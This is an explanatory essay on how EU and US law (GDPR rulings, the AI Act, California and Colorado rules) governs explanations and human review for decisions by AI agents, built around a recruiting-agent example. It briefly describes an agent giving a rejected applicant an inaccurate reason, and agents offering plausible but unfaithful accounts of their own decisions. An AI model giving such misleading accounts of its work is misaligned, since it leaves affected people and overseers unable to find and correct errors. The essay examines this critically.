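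In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the customer a proper explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

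The Court didn't say how heavily a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it, but the payroll case seems clearly to qualify. The recruiter read about ten people and never opened the other 170 files, so the ranking determined those rejections. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. One click on a summary falls well short of that. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automatic shortlisting, but a recruiter can read 180 in a few days. The company may therefore have had no right to reject her this way, however well it explained the decision.

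### What must "meaningful information" contain?

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

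Companies can't refuse to disclose information simply by calling it a trade secret. They have to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

"Actually applied" is a hard standard to meet with a language-model agent. A credit agency can look up its formula, but a company using an agent may be tempted to ask the agent how it decided, and the answer may be only a plausible guess. To comply, the company would do better to rely on the criteria, the extracted fields and the logged ranking.

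Explaining how different data would have affected a decision can also mislead. In the invented replays of the payroll case, the applicant reached the shortlist only when both faults were corrected. A company that tested each correction separately could truthfully tell her that neither restoring her dates nor making German optional would have changed the result.

### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

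The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejections as high-risk. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed most of these duties for such systems by 16 months. The Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers.

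| Article | Main requirement | Who owes it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output and know its limits | Provider | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Provider | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Competent overseers, logs for at least six months, and telling people that the system helps decide about them | Deployer | Starts 2 December 2027 |
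| 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text | Provider | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| 86 | Explaining the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Deployer | In force on paper, but doubtful in practice |

Article 86 seems well suited to the payroll applicant's case. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right would also help someone whose file a recruiter had read alongside a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

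The July regulation did not amend or postpone Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027. An employer could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can use the Article 86 right to an explanation.

The exemption for older systems leaves a longer-lasting gap. The European Parliament and Council decided that the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date. Operators of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption could free a private employer with an older recruiting tool from Article 86 indefinitely, though a court might well read it more narrowly. Agents may lose the exemption sooner than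 other software because their suppliers often replace the underlying model. Whether an applicant gets an explanation could then depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

### Agents have to identify themselves

Article 50(1) already protects people who receive an agent's messages. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whom the agent will contact, the provider must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. A label at the top of an email would be enough, but not a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant".

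The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The duty to name the person behind the agent comes from the Commission's interpretation, which a court might reject. That would be unfortunate, because people who received unsolicited emails from agents on iLands knew they were dealing with AI but not who would take responsibility.

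The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, and it covers everyone the agent deals with, no matter who deploys it. A setting like HelloRep's checkbox, which lets a business send AI replies without disclosure, seems hard to reconcile with that duty. The Act excuses private individuals who use personal agents from a deployer's duties, but the provider must still design the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

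An AI-drafted message falls outside Article 50(1) if a person properly reviews and sends it, so a clinician who checks and sends an AI draft doesn't have to mention the AI under this article. The European Commission says the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. The payroll recruiter reviewed a summary but none of the 170 emails, so those emails probably needed a label, and the agent's reply to the applicant's question certainly did.

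### California's rules for patients, applicants and bots

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, has a similar exemption for patient messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. Otherwise, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The notice must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

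That exemption covers most of the drafting tools clinics now use. Even the faulty replies that doctors sent in the simulation by Biro and colleagues would have needed no notice if the doctors had read them. The law would apply to an agent that answers clinical questions on its own, where patients have more reason to want the notice.

The main rules for job applicants come from the state's privacy agency and cover "automated decisionmaking technology". Employers that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Someone counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The payroll recruiter didn't analyse anything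 about the rejected applicants, so the rules would probably apply. An employer can avoid the rules if its recruiters actually read the files.

Covered employers must give notice before they use the tool and, on request, explain how it processed the applicant's data, what it produced and how they used the result. People can generally opt out, except from hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant could reasonably question whether a tool that loses dates from two-column CVs works for that purpose.

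California also has laws about bots, but neither of the main ones covers the recruiting agent. A law in force since 2019 bans using bots to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that they are bots. It could apply to agents that pitch paid research to strangers, but the recruiting agent isn't selling anything when it rejects an applicant. The companion chatbot law SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, but it excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations.

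### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new law to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

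Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. A tool's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. The law also applies when a person makes the final choice with the tool's help, so it reaches further than California's rules.

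An employer must disclose that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must give them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role, and explain how to get more information. Applicants can then correct false data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado defines meaningful review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. For the payroll applicant, that evidence is her CV, and anyone who opened it would probably see the missing dates.

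### What the payroll applicant could demand

The table compares her position in three places, assuming that her rejection counts as solely automated under the GDPR and that the company is large enough for California's privacy act to apply.

| | Germany, now | California, from January 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The procedure and principles applied to her data, normally within a month of her request | How the tool processed her data and how the employer used the output, normally within 45 days of her request | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days without a request |
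| Human review | Yes, if the employer relies on a contract or consent | Not guaranteed for hiring | Where commercially reasonable |
| Records | No fixed period; the AI Act's six-month logs start in December 2027 | Four years, under employment rules already in force | Three years |
| Enforcement of the explanation | The data protection authority, or the applicant in court | State authorities | The attorney general |

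Employers in Germany generally don't have to give rejected applicants a reason. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a German case from 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant wasn't entitled to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count towards evidence of discrimination. On paper, the payroll applicant therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation when an agent rejects her than when a recruiter does.

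The agent's reply, that other candidates had more payroll experience, wouldn't meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It doesn't tell her which of her data the agent used or how. An adequate answer might read:

> An AI agent ranked 180 applications, and our recruiter considered only the top ten. You ranked 94th. The agent required German and five years of payroll work. Its record of your CV showed no German and no dates for your payroll jobs. If the record had shown six years of payroll work and German had been optional, you would have ranked 6th and made the shortlist.

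The company would also have to say whether it relied on a contract, a law or her consent to decide this way. It would find it hard to send the letter without also offering to reconsider her, and that offer may be the main benefit of requiring the letter.

In California, she can't yet insist on that explanation, because employers have until January to comply. But she can already ask a company covered by the state's privacy act for the personal information it holds about her, and request corrections. GDPR Articles 15 and 16 give her similar rights in Germany, whether or not the decision was automated. If the company sends her the extracted fields, she will see the blank dates without needing an explanation of the model. These older privacy rights are probably her quickest way to find the fault in both California and Germany.

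From January, an answer in California would look much like the German letter, except that the employer could omit the last sentence, about what would have changed the result. The employer could also leave out trade secrets, and she couldn't sue under these rules for a better answer.

### People and tasks the law didn't foresee

If the recruiting agent emails an applicant's former manager for a reference in the EU, it should identify itself and its employer, but Article 50 doesn't require it to tell the manager what will happen to the reply. The manager could use the GDPR to ask for their own personal data, which may include little of the agent's reasoning about the applicant. Most US states that regulate automated decisions protect applicants but not the people who help to assess them.

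An agent can also move from an ordinary task into a regulated one. A company may buy an agent to manage email, and a recruiter may later ask it to sort the applications in the inbox. The agent is then ranking people for a job, even though nobody has installed anything new. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, once it applies, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and a recruiter might not realize that a single request could have that effect.

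Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That is sensible for a dedicated recruiting product, but the inventory for a general office agent would be out of date as soon as a user found a new use for it. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, even if its task stays the same.

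The Colorado law gives suppliers and employers different duties. A supplier must give employers documentation only if it offered or configured the tool for important decisions. An employer that uses a general assistant to rank applicants may still have to give them an explanation, but it only has to pass on the details about the tool that the supplier has provided. An applicant may therefore learn little more than that software ranked her.

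### When several companies share the answer

The payroll fault began in an extraction tool, and the tool's supplier may not know that recruiters use it. Under Colorado law, a company that makes a component isn't a "developer" if someone else builds the component into a decision system without the company's knowledge. This is fair to the supplier, but it leaves no one with a duty to warn employers that the tool loses dates from two-column CVs.

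When an automated decision unlawfully discriminates, Colorado law requires courts to divide liability between the system's developer and deployer according to each one's fault. It also voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other. Employers can therefore no longer use a contract to pass that risk to suppliers, which should give them a reason to question suppliers more closely. *Mobley v. Workday* may settle part of the same issue under federal law.

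In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling can make a company answerable for the scores it produces. But SCHUFA compiled scores for its own business, whereas a recruiting supplier usually processes applications on the employer's instructions. In that case, the employer will owe the explanation and must get the facts from its suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act will require written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and the companies that supply their tools and components, and the July regulation added fines for breaking that rule. Until December 2027, the employer depends on what its contracts say.

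### A lawful explanation can still be wrong

The payroll company could meet Colorado's first requirement by writing that software had ranked applications on experience and language skills, and that the applicant wasn't selected. If she asked for more, the company would have to name the tool and the kinds and sources of data it used, such as "employment history, from your CV". These statements would be true but wouldn't mention the blank field, which she could find only by asking for the data itself.

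The other laws may not prevent a similar result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, but a language model could write a fluent letter that gets them wrong. The Court's words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason, but this helps only if someone discovers that the reason was invented. None of these provisions expressly requires a company to replay a decision or otherwise test whether its explanation is faithful, even if the company keeps records as full as the Minimal Explanation Packet.

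Companies can also delete records at different times. The GDPR requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, and German employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months. If a log outlasts the applicant's file, no one can tell from the log alone that the blank dates were a mistake.

### Would stricter duties help?

The best argument for stricter duties is that companies can avoid the present ones through human review that may accomplish little. Review exempts a patient message from AB 3030, takes an AI draft outside Article 50(1) and can take a hiring tool outside California's rules. Companies therefore have a reason to add a quick approval step and present it as real oversight. Applying Colorado's definition to the original decision as well as the appeal would make that harder.

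Enforcement is also limited. Applicants in Colorado can't sue under the new law, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Critics of these duties can point to the burden they impose. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Colorado's legislators dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments amid growing concern about overregulation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Notices may also achieve little. Even the European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing labels they see all the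 time.

This is a good argument against more notices, but it is weaker against answering applicants individually. If one in ten of the 170 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the recruiter would need less than six hours. Sending applicants the extracted fields would take almost no work, since the fields already exist. An impact assessment takes more work and wouldn't tell an applicant what happened to her application, but it might have prevented the need for an explanation by leading the company to test the agent on differently formatted CVs before using it.
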